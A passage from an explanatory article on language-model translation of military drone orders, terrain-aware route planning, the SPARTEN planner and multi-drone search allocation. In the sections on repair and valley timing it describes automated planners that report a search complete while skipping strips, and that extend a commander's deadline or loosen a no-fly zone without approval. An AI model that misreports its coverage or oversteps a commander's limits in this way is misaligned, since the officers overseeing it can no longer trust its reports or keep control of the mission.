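Longer missions remained difficult. Six of nine scored trials failed when a model supervised a mission of nearly 38 minutes, almost as long as the valley mission. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute part of the trouble with multi-step missions to their own tools, which tracked only the current leg but reported on the mission as a whole. The models acted on those reports. In the valley, a similar fault could end the search after one pass with a report that the drones had finished.

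None of these tests began with a military order. ASCEND produced a route on a map, PEACE and "Say the Mission" ran in simulation, and the real flights were civilian or experimental.

### Valid translations that are wrong

Some of the worst translation errors produce no error message. A simulated task from Ping and colleagues is a mild example. The instruction was to reach a goal and, "along the way", one of two intermediate targets. The resulting formula requires the drone to reach the goal and one of the targets, but in either order. The simulated drone happened to visit the target first, so the flight looked correct.

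The formula for their real flight has a similar weakness, because it translates "Search the three rescue areas" as a requirement to enter each area once. Translated this way, the order to watch the valley would be complete as soon as a drone crossed the valley's edge.

Place names cause another kind of error. Suppose the village in the valley is called Novo Selo ("new village"), a name shared by many places in the Balkans. The map service returns one that is 80 km away, and the software draws a valid restricted zone around it. The planner then sends a drone over the village it was supposed to avoid. Software could catch this fairly easily by warning the staff officer about any restricted zone that doesn't affect the route.

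A dropped exception is harder to catch. If the commander says "watch the valley, except the quarry, where our own patrol is", a model that leaves out the exception still produces a complete and valid specification. The drones then circle above the patrol and may reveal its position. No rule can flag the missing exception, because most orders don't have one.

Coordinates can also be swapped. Swapping latitude and longitude usually moves a point to another country, which a simple range check will detect. On a military grid the error is less obvious because both numbers can still be plausible. If a village is 48.2 km east and 51.7 km north of the grid's corner, a swap puts the point 51.7 km east and 48.2 km north, and the restricted zone meant for the village ends up almost 5 km away.

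### Read-back, schema checks and repair

Soldiers on the radio guard against misunderstanding by read-back, in which the receiver repeats the order and the sender confirms or corrects it. Software can do the same, but it should generate the read-back from the finished specification, preferably through a fixed template, and mark the zone on a map of the valley. If the language model instead paraphrases the commander's sentence, "avoid Novo Selo" will look right even if the specification has the wrong village.

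Even if the read-back is accurate, the commander still has to notice what is missing. The software could display the original order and highlight every phrase that no field accounts for, so that the words "except the quarry" would stand out. But it would have to link words to fields correctly, and if the same language model did the linking, it could repeat its mistake.

A schema check compares the translation with a description of the form that valid data must take. For example, the drones in Iannoli and colleagues' system accept a take-off command only if it contains a height above zero. Such checks are good at catching missing or nonsensical values, but they cannot catch a plausible value in the wrong place, and on their own they do little to enforce permissions. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test on small connected devices in which ordinary schema checks refused none of 138 attempts to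 exceed the model's permissions, while checks that included the permissions refused all of them. In the valley, the checking software must therefore use the field that specifies who may change what.

Some systems go further and correct a bad value. The safety layer in Uysal and colleagues' system blocks a step that would leave the permitted area, but it replaces an out-of-range height with the nearest permitted one. This keeps the drone safe but can spoil the mission. If such a layer cut the valley drones' height by a fifth, their 500-metre camera strips would shrink to 400 metres on flat ground, and eight passes would miss a fifth of the valley.

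Repair is for orders that are valid but impossible to carry out. Ping and colleagues demonstrated it in simulation by instructing a drone to always avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 20 seconds, much like the valley clause. The obstacle lay directly in the way, and the drone could not fly around it in time. The planner first found a minimal set of requirements that could not all be met, and traced the conflict to the deadline. A language model then chose whether to loosen the timing or the place, and the planner calculated by how much, extending the deadline to 30 seconds. The software never loosens obstacle or no-fly rules.

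That division of labour is sensible, because the model makes a choice about meaning and never changes the numbers. But the repaired formula goes straight back to the planner, which would be a mistake in the valley. Suppose a headwind prevents the last images from arriving before minute 36. Repair would move the limit from 32 to 36, and the commander would get the report at minute 44, possibly after the brigade has started to cross the river. Only the commander may change the deadline, so the software should propose the repair to the commander. The protection for no-fly zones also depends on the translation. If the model recorded the village as a place to avoid where possible, repair could allow a drone to enter it.

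Repair also doesn't correct errors that leave the order feasible. If the commander says "fourteen minutes" and the speech recognition software produces "forty", the planner still finds a route, so no repair takes place.

### The Orchestrator contest

The Pentagon has been testing systems of this kind with military operators since early 2026. On 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for commercial technology, opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The unit and its partners, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy, want an orchestrator, software that turns one person's instruction into coordinated tasks for several unmanned vehicles. It must accept voice, text and touch, and work with vehicles from different makers. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who then led the group, wanted people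 to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample commands from the guidance for companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is easy to translate because it fits a formation tool. A harder command orders the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for new tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't specify what they should do if a threat does cross, so the orchestrator would have to request clarification or guess.

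Translating that command into temporal logic also requires a weaker operator than the obvious choice, "until". In the logic that Ping and colleagues use, "hold position until a threat crosses the line" is satisfied only if a threat crosses within the stated time. If the enemy stays away, vehicles that hold position all day fail to satisfy the formula. A weaker operator would also accept waiting for the whole period.

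Two other requirements concern jamming. The orchestrator must work with an intermittent connection, and may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. According to Breaking Defense, it must also give operators a realistic picture of their communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". This matters because an officer who has corrected the village zone on a screen needs to know whether the drones have received the correction.

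Several large AI companies joined the contest on different terms. OpenAI partnered with two defence companies the Pentagon had selected, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two unnamed sources said its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets.

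If the description is accurate, that limit matters, because a model that only translates cannot fire a weapon. The model's work can still cause harm, though. In the valley, the translation determines which ground the drones search, which vehicles they look for and how far they stay from the village. A swapped grid reference could lead an armed swarm to attack the wrong place, even if OpenAI's model had no authority over targets.

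Google withdrew from the contest after its submission had been among the successful ones, notifying the government on 11 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (April 2026). The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg saw. SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were also competing, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*, which cites Bloomberg. TechRadar notes that Elon Musk had earlier argued against using AI for new lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human oversight.

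The contest was supposed to last about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced but named no winners, saying it would publish the results once the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. Neither article gives a figure for how often an orchestrator misunderstood an order.

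## Fitting the flight plan to the terrain

A finished mission specification gives the planner the outline of the valley, the type of vehicle, the deadline and the village zone, but not the height of the ground. That comes from an elevation model, a digital map of ground height that is usually a grid. ArduPilot's *Terrain Following*, a guide to a widely used open-source autopilot, offers free data with one height for every 30 metres of ground, or every 100 metres in a coarser version.

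In terrain-aware planning, software uses this model to check that the drone will stay far enough above the ground, that its camera will have a clear view of the area it is searching, and that no hill will block the radio link to the ground control station.

### Clearance, camera view and radio link

Clearance is the drone's planned height above sea level minus the height of the ground below it. The planner has to calculate this along each entire leg, because a straight leg between two safe points can run through a ridge.

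The software tests whether the camera can see a point on the ground by drawing a straight line between them and reading the elevation model at intervals along it. If the ground rises above the line anywhere, the point is hidden. Terrain rarely blocks the view of a camera that looks straight down. If the view is 60° wide, its outermost rays lean only 30° from the vertical, so only a slope steeper than 60° can hide anything. A sideways view is blocked more easily, but the drone needs one to see any ground inside the village zone. From 300 metres outside the village and about 350 metres up, a barn 10 metres high hides a strip of ground about 9 metres deep, enough to conceal a truck. The planner would count that strip as visible, because a grid of 30-metre squares is too coarse to show a barn.

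Visibility is also a matter of degree. In a mountain search experiment, *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) used elevation data to identify which points in the camera's view were undetectable. The remaining points were more likely to be detected the more squarely the camera faced them.

The radio test uses the same straight line, drawn from the ground station's antenna to the drone. Suppose the station is at the near end of the valley and the drone is 5 km away, 300 metres above the valley floor. Two kilometres from the station, the line is only 120 metres up, so a spur 150 metres high will block it. The drone would have to climb above 375 metres to restore the link, and descending for a closer look would lower the line further. Buildings can also block the link. The AAIB, which investigates air accidents in the UK, examined the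 loss of a drone over Brixton in London in 2018. It concluded that the link probably failed when strong wind carried the drone over a five-storey building, which blocked the signal.

A planner for the Thai army's artillery division, from a project that began in 2004, already made all three checks. Trisirisatayawong and Cheewinsiriwat's *Automatic Flight Planning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Utilizing GIS Analysis* describes how it plans a photograph of a single target. The software lays out possible camera positions around the target, for example every 500 metres. It removes positions where a hill hides the target, then those that are inside restricted areas, too close to the ground, at an angle the camera cannot manage, or out of sight of the control station. It also calculates the sun's position, so that the target won't be in shadow. A person picks one of the remaining positions, and the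 software draws a straight line from there to the airfield. Because the control station is normally at the airfield, the radio line-of-sight check also shows that no hill blocks that line, though the drone may still pass uncomfortably close to one.

### Finding a route on a graph

Few routes can be a single straight line, so planners usually turn the airspace into a graph of points (nodes) joined by possible legs (edges). Each edge has a number, called its weight, which may combine its length, the climb it requires and anything else the designers want the drone to avoid. The planner looks for the chain of edges from start to finish with the lowest total weight.

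A common method, A* ("A star"), keeps a list of possible routes, ranked by each route's penalty so far plus an estimate of the penalty still to come. It repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first finished route to reach the top of the list has the lowest possible penalty.

The choice of route depends on how the designers weighted climbing against distance, a setting the staff officer may never see. Suppose one route to the valley crosses a ridge, with 3 km of flying and a 200-metre climb, and another goes around it on level ground for 3.6 km. If each metre of climb counts as five metres of distance, the ridge route counts as 4,000 metres and the level one as 3,600, so the drone goes around. If each metre of climb counts as only two metres of distance, the ridge route counts as 3,400 metres, so the drone crosses the ridge.

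Searching in three dimensions takes much more computing than searching on a flat map. *AELF* (2026), a system for drones exploring unfamiliar ground, therefore runs A* on a flat grid and adds the heights afterwards:

```
height at point i = highest ground from point i−p to point i+p, plus clearance
```

Because the formula includes the ground up to *p* points ahead, the drone starts to climb before it reaches a ridge. If the ground at four successive points is at 0, 0, 50 and 200 metres, the clearance is 100 metres and *p* is 1, the drone flies at 100, 150, 300 and 300 metres, reaching its full height one point early. But the software chooses the route before it sets the heights, so it may send the drone over a ridge unless the costs on the flat grid account for slopes.

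Designers also have to decide which rules the planner may break in exchange for a penalty. *Path Planning for Multi-Copter UAV Formation Employing a Generalized Particle Swarm Optimization* (2025) adds a penalty for every metre the drone flies below its minimum clearance, and makes the penalty infinite at or below ground level. A planner using that rule could accept a slightly low pass if the route scored well enough in other respects. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026), which plans for several decision-makers with different aims, instead treats limits on altitude, turns and climb angles as fixed for all of them. A fixed limit is clearly right for the village.

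### Covering the valley in strips

Once the drones reach the valley, they have to bring every part of the ground into view. Finding the best order to visit every patch is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which becomes intractable as the area grows. Planners therefore divide the area into simpler pieces, according to *Coverage Path Planning*, a survey of 125 works by Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026). A common approach is to cut the ground around obstacles into cells and sweep each cell in parallel strips, as a farmer ploughs a field. Other methods choose the strips to reduce the number of turns.

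The camera determines how wide a strip can be. Suppose it takes pictures 4,000 pixels wide and the analyst needs each pixel to cover no more than 0.10 metres of ground. The strip can then be 400 metres wide. For a camera with a 60° view, the height above ground follows from the geometry:

```
height = strip width / (2 × tan 30°) = 400 / 1.155 = 346 m
```

The strips should overlap, because wind and small steering errors would otherwise leave gaps. *Coverage Path Planning in Precision Agriculture* (2024) gives the distance between passes as (1 − *d*) times the strip width, where *d* is the fraction of each strip that overlaps the next. An overlap of a quarter puts the passes 300 metres apart, so 13 passes cover the valley's 4 km width exactly, for a total of 78 km of flying.

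This is how the plan drawn by hand compares with two plans based on the camera:

| Detail per pixel | Strip width | Height above ground | Distance between passes | Passes | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 m (drawn by hand) | 500 m | 433 m | 500 m, no overlap | 8 | 48 km |
| 0.10 m | 400 m | 346 m | 300 m | 13 | 78 km |
| 0.05 m | 200 m | 173 m | 150 m | 27 | 162 km |

The last row might apply if the analyst has to tell a rocket launcher from a timber lorry. Halving the size of each pixel roughly doubles the distance to fly, and two drones can't fly even the 78 km plan in 30 minutes. The height could also be a problem. 346 metres is over 1,100 feet, so the airspace cell would have to clear a much taller block than the 500 feet of a typical medium-range flight.

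Mapping surveys need far more overlap because software has to match features between neighbouring pictures to join them. The drone surveys of Australian barley fields in *BAWSeg* (2026) used 80 per cent overlap. At 120 metres above the ground, each pixel covered about 6.35 centimetres. In the valley, 80 per cent overlap at 0.10 metres per pixel would require 46 passes and 276 km of flying. A planner designed for mapping could therefore reject a search that the drones could manage with less overlap.

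The direction of the strips also matters. If the drones fly across the valley, they need 20 passes of 4 km. This adds only 2 km to the total distance, but it requires 19 turns instead of 12, and the drones must climb and descend the valley sides on every pass.

The calculation assumes that the drone stays 346 metres above the ground. If it holds a constant height above sea level and the ground rises by 200 metres, it will be only 146 metres up and its strip will narrow to 169 metres. With passes still 300 metres apart, the drone misses 131 metres of ground between each pair, or 44 per cent of that part of the valley. The overlap between strips prevents gaps until the ground has risen by about 86 metres. At the lower height needed for 0.05 metres per pixel, the drone would fly into the hillside.

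People are unlikely to notice the gaps from the pictures, because where the ground is higher, the camera is closer and the images are sharper than the analyst asked for. If the software assumes flat ground when it calculates coverage, it will report a complete search, and the commander will believe that the valley has no launchers. The planner can prevent this by raising the flight path with the ground, or by calculating the true strip width from the elevation model and adding passes where the strip narrows.

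### The SPARTEN planner

SPARTEN shows how a planner can combine terrain with a military request. The company Charles River Analytics developed it for the US Army, and Stouch, Zeidman and colleagues, in *Coevolving Collection Plans for UAS Constellations*, described it in 2011. (The name stands for Spatially Produced Airspace Routes from Tactical Evolved Networks.)

A human mission planner fills in a request that closely resembles the valley's mission specification. The request contains an area, start and end times, restricted zones and smaller places of special interest, each with a type of target such as a soldier on foot or a pickup truck. The area can range from a few square kilometres to a few thousand. A separate database supplies details of the available aircraft, including their launch sites, endurance and sensors.

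SPARTEN then lays a graph called the "air maneuver network" over the area. Drones can fly each edge in either direction, but the software scores the directions separately because of the wind and the sensors. The network can have several levels, though the published work used only one. For most concerns, the software calculates a "cost factor map" in advance, which gives every edge a value at each time. It can then score a plan quickly by looking up most of the values it needs.

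One of these maps gives the probability of detecting a target from each edge. This probability depends on the type of target, the sensor, the time of day and the weather. The plan's score is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the time spent on each edge. One minute at 0.9 and three minutes at 0.5 give a score of 0.6. A plan can therefore score higher if the drone spends longer over open fields, where a truck is easy to see, than over woods, where a truck is more likely to be hidden. The planner needs other objectives to prevent that.

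There are ten objectives in all, each with a score from 0 to 1:

| Objective | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the area's edges that a drone flies at least once |
| Sensor performance | Average probability of detecting the target |
| Military value | Importance of the ground covered, such as crossroads and likely ambush sites |
| Emphasis on named areas | Coverage of the places of special interest |
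| Latency | How often the drones revisit each edge (0 for one visit on average, 0.5 for two) |
| Ground station range | How well the ground control station can see the drones along the route |
| Restricted zone compliance | Share of flying time spent outside the zones |
| Adverse weather avoidance | How far the route avoids bad weather |
| Linearity | How much the routes curve |
| Collision avoidance | How well the drones keep apart |

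The person gives each objective except collision avoidance a weight from 0 to 10, and the software scales the weights to add up to 1. The sensor performance and ground station range objectives correspond to the camera and radio checks. None of the objectives measures ground clearance, so presumably somebody had to place the network high enough to be safe.

SPARTEN searches for good plans with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of complete plans by selection and random change. A graph search such as A* suits costs that add up along a route, but coverage doesn't add up this way because flying an edge a second time covers nothing new.

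The software compares plans two at a time. The plan with fewer collisions wins, where a collision means two drones on the same edge at the same moment. If neither plan has any, the one that scores better on the weighted objectives wins. The software then makes new plans from the winners. It swaps whole flights between two plans, or cuts two flights and joins the start of one to the end of the other by the shortest path. It also inserts detours to new points and replaces stretches of route with shortcuts.

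SPARTEN first runs a separate search for each objective, with ten plans per search by default, and a person watching the results decides when to stop each one. It then pools the best plans, adds some random ones and searches on all the objectives together, typically for 200 to 5,000 generations, with no further input from the person. Stouch and colleagues chose this approach because a standard alternative, which favours plans that are at least as good as the others on every objective, works poorly with as many as ten objectives. They had not yet tested whether their approach worked better.

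Their results are illustrations from four runs of 300 generations. Three runs pursued a single objective (coverage, military value or sensor performance), and the fourth combined them. The coverage run left very few edges unflown. Its first plans also scored fairly well on coverage but included collisions. Coverage rose steadily after selection removed the collisions. The software displayed its plans as coloured maps showing where coverage was missing or detection was poor. Stouch and colleagues considered the maps essential because the raw scores mean little to mission planners.

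The runs show that the method can produce plausible plans, but not that they are better than a soldier's. The team did not compare them with human plans or another algorithm's, and had not yet tested them in flight. Charles River Analytics later added an objective to keep the drone from being heard on the ground, under another Army contract. In an undated account of its work on such methods, the company acknowledged that there was no way to compare the strengths and weaknesses of the new optimisation approaches. The US Air Force's research laboratory was paying the company to design a way to do so.

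### What the weights do

Stouch and colleagues describe the weighting in two ways. In one passage, the software multiplies each score by its weight, as most people would expect. The rule that chooses between plans works differently:

```
T = sum over all objectives of: weight × sign(score of A − score of B)
```

The sign is +1 if plan A is better on that objective, −1 if plan B is better, and 0 if they are equal. Plan A wins if T is positive. How much better one plan is does not affect the result.

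Here is an invented comparison with three objectives:

| Objective | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.60 | A |
| Sensor performance | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.51 | A |
| Ground station range | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | B |
| Weighted sum | | 0.501 | 0.644 | B |

T is 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.50, so the rule picks plan A, even though its radio link is far worse than plan B's and its two advantages are tiny. A weighted sum would pick plan B by a wide margin.

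An objective whose scores range widely can dominate a weighted sum even if its weight is small. Counting only the signs prevents this, but it also discards the information that plan A barely has a radio link.

In the example, any two objectives together outweigh the third, so weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have the same effect as three equal weights unless the plans tie on an objective. A staff officer worried about the radio link could raise its weight to 0.45 and still get plan A, because the other two weights would add up to 0.55. Once the weight passes 0.50, the radio link alone decides every comparison, however small the difference. With ten objectives, changing a weight has a less abrupt effect, but the weight still works as a number of votes.

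The rule can also rank plans in a cycle. With the original weights, if three plans score (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Which plan survives then depends on which pairs the software compares.

A weighted sum would avoid the circles but would not protect the village. Suppose a plan spends one minute of 50 in the restricted zone and covers 2 per cent more of the valley as a result. With a weight of 0.40 for coverage and 0.25 for compliance, it gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so it scores higher than a plan that avoids the village. The sign rule also favours flying over the village, because coverage has more votes. SPARTEN treated restricted zones as one more objective, with a weight that the user could set to zero.

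This undermines the field that specifies who may change what. Only the commander may change the village zone, but anyone who can set its weight to zero can in effect delete it. The village and the minimum clearance should therefore be constraints that every plan must meet, and weights should be used only for preferences such as revisiting crossroads. It would also help to show the officer two or three finished plans with their coverage, time out of radio contact and detection probabilities, because most people can choose between plans more easily than they can predict the effect of a weight.

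### What planners do now

Terrain following is now a common option in civilian software, but users often have to switch it on. Karakontis, Petsanis and colleagues found in *Terrain-Aware Adaptation for Two-Dimensional UAV Path Planners* (2025) that popular commercial planners typically treat an area as flat and plan flights at a fixed altitude. *Survey (Plan Pattern)*, an older guide to the ground station software QGroundControl, gives fixed altitude as the default. ArduPilot's terrain-following setting is also off by default.

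Freefly Systems' *Terrain Follow* describes one such option. The ground station reads the elevation model along each strip and adds a point to the flight plan wherever the required height has changed by more than a set tolerance. With a target height of 100 metres and a tolerance of 10, a drone may pass 92 metres above an 8-metre rise without adjusting. The aircraft carries no terrain data and flies straight lines between the points. Before launch, an operator can compare the planned heights with the ground, and any segment below the terrain is marked in red.

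That option covers only the search pattern. The drone flies straight to the first strip. To return, it climbs to a height measured from the launch point, then flies straight back. A drone launched in a valley and returning at 150 metres above its launch point could hit ground that rises 200 metres, even if every search pass was safe. Losing the radio link could trigger such a return, depending on the instructions in the flight plan.

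ArduPilot instead stores terrain data on the aircraft itself. By default, the autopilot checks the terrain up to 2 km ahead and starts climbing in time to clear rising ground. It can also follow the terrain on the way home. However, if the data for the ground between two planned points is missing, it estimates the heights from those at the two points, so the estimate would leave out any ridge between them.

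Some military planning software also makes the camera and radio checks. Kutta's *ISR Mission Planner* analyses the range of ground radios, routes drones around no-fly zones, and works out where each should circle and where its camera should point. NV5's *dPlan Simplifies UAV Surveillance Mission Planning* describes a planner that starts from the image detail an analyst needs, rated on a standard scale for military imagery (confirming a tank might require level 5, for example). Software then calculates the line of sight and image quality for a grid of points around the target, and dPlan chooses a drone and a position. It combines the route, the target's priority and the required image quality into a single score, so the problem of how to weight them remains. Both descriptions come from the companies, are undated, and include no test results.

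Karakontis and colleagues extended an existing planner for flat ground so that it adjusts a drone's height and camera angle to the terrain. They compared the three-dimensional models produced by each method, using the same total number of images for both. A combined score for accuracy and completeness, with a tolerance of 10 centimetres, rose from 27 to 62 per cent for a simulated village but stayed at 61 per cent for a pile of pallets on fairly level ground. They also flew three drones over a university campus in Athens and found fewer gaps in the resulting model. But the method needs a preliminary flight to measure the site, which in the valley would take time and could warn the enemy. Better models of buildings are also only indirect evidence that the method would help find trucks.

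*Ergodic Trajectory Planning with Dynamic Sensor Footprints* (2025) describes a planner that flies a drone high for a coarse view of a wide area and lowers it where it predicts more information. That could cut much of the valley drones' 162 km search. The tests over mountains and valleys were simulations, and the real drones flew indoors, no more than a metre above the floor.

### Errors in the map

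All these planners depend on the elevation model. Gunetti wrote in a 2011 thesis, *An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs*, that planning data in general is at best incomplete and that some of it may be wrong.

Even a good model is approximate. ArduPilot's guide gives a typical vertical accuracy of 5 metres for its current data, compared with a target of 16 metres for the older space shuttle data. In the coarser version, each height is an average over about nine of the finer squares. If one of those squares contains a rock rising 90 metres above the rest, the average rises by only 10 metres, and a planner would route a low-flying drone into the rock. Thailand's army planners worked with 100-metre data and judged it too coarse for rugged country, where targets are usually hidden in small valleys.

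Sometimes the data is badly wrong. In early 2026, ArduPilot's developers found that software could treat missing values in the coarse data as ocean, even in the middle of a land mass (*Serious terrain data error and how to fix your vehicle*). Suppose a valley floor is 500 metres above sea level and the data puts part of it at zero. A drone set to stay 346 metres above the ground would try to descend to 154 metres below the real valley floor. *Dev Call Jan 12, 2026* mentions a plane lost "diving into the ground". The developers fixed the data in February, and newer versions of the autopilot block takeoff with the old files unless the user overrides the check. Older versions give no such warning.

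People can also introduce the error. The UK's accident records for late 2021 include a drone that hit a hillside in Scotland because somebody had entered incorrect elevation data for its route (AAIB, 2022).

Elevation data may not show trees, masts or wires. Some elevation models show bare ground, while others, including ArduPilot's, include treetops and buildings. Neither kind reliably shows a thin mast or a power cable on a 30-metre grid. Sentera's *Terrain Following* warns that its software doesn't account for trees, buildings or power lines, and that recent construction may be missing from the data. The AAIB recorded an accident in Wales in which a drone followed its programmed route correctly and hit a tree because the route was lower than the treetops.

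A flight plan that worked before can fail if a new obstacle has appeared. The AAIB (2018) investigated a drone that was repeating a programmed flight over a construction site. All the points in the plan were at 400 feet, higher than any of the cranes, but the drone hit a crane while climbing to the first point. That crane had not been there on the previous flight. The pilot and an observer, watching from a car park, found it hard to judge how close the drone was.

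A large height margin guards against many of these errors, but the pictures show less detail. Software can catch some of the others. Software from the drone maker Wingtra compares the drone's measured altitude before take-off with the height in the elevation model, and warns the operator if they differ too much. In the valley, this check would reveal a launch site recorded in the model as ocean, but not a missing ridge or a new mast 5 km away.

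## Urgency, and dividing the area among drones

With a reliable elevation model, the planner can work out where the drones may safely fly. How thoroughly they should search depends on how much time they have, which an order may describe only as "urgent". That word has at least four meanings, and the planner needs different data for each.

### Four meanings of "urgent"

| Meaning | What the planner needs | Effect in the valley |
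|---|---|---|
| There is a deadline | A time limit that every plan must meet | Rules out plans whose last images arrive after minute 32 |
| The request outranks others | A place in the queue for drones | Gets the valley a drone before a routine patrol, but doesn't speed up the search |
| The information loses value with time | A rate at which a sighting goes stale | Changes the order of the passes and how soon the drones send each picture |
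| The commander accepts more risk | Looser limits, or a lower standard of coverage | Lets the drones skip ground or fly lower |

A request's deadline is separate from its rank, though the two are easy to confuse because they often go together. For example, a company may want to know within ten minutes whether a footbridge is still standing, but its request may still rank below the valley search. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Tactical Air Strike Request* (2019), a form for requesting air strikes, has one box for priority and another for time, which offers options such as "ASAP" and "NLT" (not later than). The medical evacuation card *9-Line MEDEVAC* instead has a single line for precedence, from "Urgent" to "Convenience". That is probably enough for evacuation, since the patient with the least time left is usually the one to fetch first.

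The unit that requests information doesn't necessarily set the request's priority. British staff collate requests from intelligence, operations and targeting and rank them by the commander's priorities, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023). Under an older US Army manual, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, a corps ranks its own requests in one list with those of the units above and below it. A battalion can therefore call its valley search urgent, but the staff who rank requests may still place it below others.

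A picture can meet the deadline and still be out of date. Suppose the launchers move so often that a sighting loses half its value every 20 minutes. At minute 40, a picture from minute 5 has kept 30 per cent of its value and one from minute 32 has kept 76 per cent. The drones should visit the most likely hiding places first if they send each picture at once and the artillery can act on it. If the commander will act only on the full report at minute 40, the drones should visit those places last, so that the sightings are fresh. A planner that has only a deadline would rate both orders equally. Since the brigade doesn't cross the river until evening, a search shortly before the crossing may also be worth more than one now.

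Of the things urgency can mean in an order, permission to take more risk is the most dangerous to leave unstated. It could allow the drones to skip parts of the area, fly low enough to hit a tree, or pass closer to the village. A commander might accept losing a drone but still refuse to let one near the village.

If the form has only one field for urgency, a programmer has already decided how it affects the plan, and the officer who ticks it may mean something different. An officer who means that the deadline is strict could trigger a rule that reduces coverage. The report would arrive on time, but part of the valley would go unsearched without anyone on the staff having decided that. The valley's mission specification has separate fields for deadline and priority, but it also needs fields for how quickly the information goes out of date and which risks the commander accepts. If the officer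 leaves the risk field blank, the planner should assume that the commander accepts no extra risk.

### Timing the valley search

The search at 0.10 metres per pixel takes 13 passes of 6 km each, or 78 km of flying. The drones in the original order lack the speed and endurance for that, so suppose the battalion borrows some that fly at 20 metres a second and can stay up for well over an hour. Each pass then takes five minutes.

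| Drones | Passes for the busiest drone | Search time | Left of the 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 65 minutes | None |
| 2 | 7 | 35 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 5 | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |

Covering the whole area with two drones leaves only five minutes before the deadline for the flight to the valley, the turns and the analysis. The staff officer had set aside eight minutes for the analyst alone. A third drone would solve the problem, but the order allows only two.

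The planner can also save time by searching less ground. Suppose all the roads and firm ground lie in eight of the 13 strips. Two drones can fly four strips each in 20 minutes, which leaves time for everything else. An experienced soldier might knowingly make the same choice, but if the planner makes it and reports only "search complete, no launchers found", the commander will think the drones covered the whole valley. The map of firm ground may also be wrong, for example if a marsh has dried out enough to carry a truck. The plan should therefore show the staff officer the five skipped strips before launch, and the final report should list them again.

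### Minimising the time of the last drone

All the figures in the table are for passes divided as evenly as possible among the drones. If one of two drones flew 12 passes and the other flew only 1, they would cover the same 78 km of searching, but it would take 60 minutes. A planner that minimised total distance might send a single drone, because a second one adds another trip out and back. For a mission with a deadline, planners usually instead minimise the makespan, which is the time at which the last drone finishes.

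When the drones search in strips, the planner can simply divide the area among them. The DARP method in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Coverage Mission Planning Platform for Remote Sensing Applications* (2022) gives each drone its own part, so their paths never cross. The parts can be equal or follow percentages the user sets, which would help if one drone had a weaker battery.

When the drones visit separate points, the planner has to divide the points among them. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) starts with the point farthest from the base. The software works out how long each drone's round trip would become with that point added, and gives the point to the drone whose trip would be shortest. It repeats this for the remaining points, from farthest to nearest. Each drone then flies to the nearest of its unvisited points until it has visited them all. Starting with the distant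 points makes sense because they are harder to fit in late than nearby ones. The method is quick but doesn't guarantee the best division.

Sautenkov and colleagues count a drone as finished when it is back at base. The commander in the valley is waiting for the last picture, which may arrive long before the last drone lands. Suppose that under plan A the last picture arrives at minute 30 and the last drone lands at minute 40, while under plan B these happen at minutes 34 and 37. A planner that minimises return time will select plan B, and the commander will get the last picture four minutes later than under plan A.

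The makespan also doesn't depend on which ground the drones search first. In *Priority-Aware Multi-Robot Coverage Path Planning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply the time it takes to finish each important zone by the zone's weight. They first minimise the sum, then the makespan. On nine simulated maps, this reduced the weighted delay by 62.5 per cent on average compared with a standard method, while the makespan rose by 9.7 per cent. The large reduction in delay is unsurprising, since the standard method wasn't designed to put any zone first. The increase in makespan is small, but the same percentage would add more than three minutes to the valley's 35-minute search and use up most of the time left before the deadline.

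### The UAV-SwarmAgent tests

UAV-SwarmAgent, developed by researchers in Moscow and Hong Kong, combines this allocation method with plain-language orders. An operator types one sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A language model that can also read images marks up to 15 points to inspect on an older aerial map, placing one on each building or vehicle and spreading others over areas such as forest or water. The operator sees the points before the software divides them among the drones. A smaller model, meant to run on each drone, then examines a picture every 16 metres along the route and reports any that seem to show the incident.

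The team ran 255 simulated missions, and the drones found the incident in 244 of them (95.7 per cent). In 150 of the missions, one to five drones looked for a burning building on 30 maps. A second set of 135 missions, 30 of which also belong to the first set, compared three planning models, with three drones and four kinds of incident:

| Incident | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen 3.8 Max | Share of reported pictures that showed the incident (median) |
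|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning building | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 0.68 |
| Wildfire | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.57 |
| Vehicle collision | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.74 |
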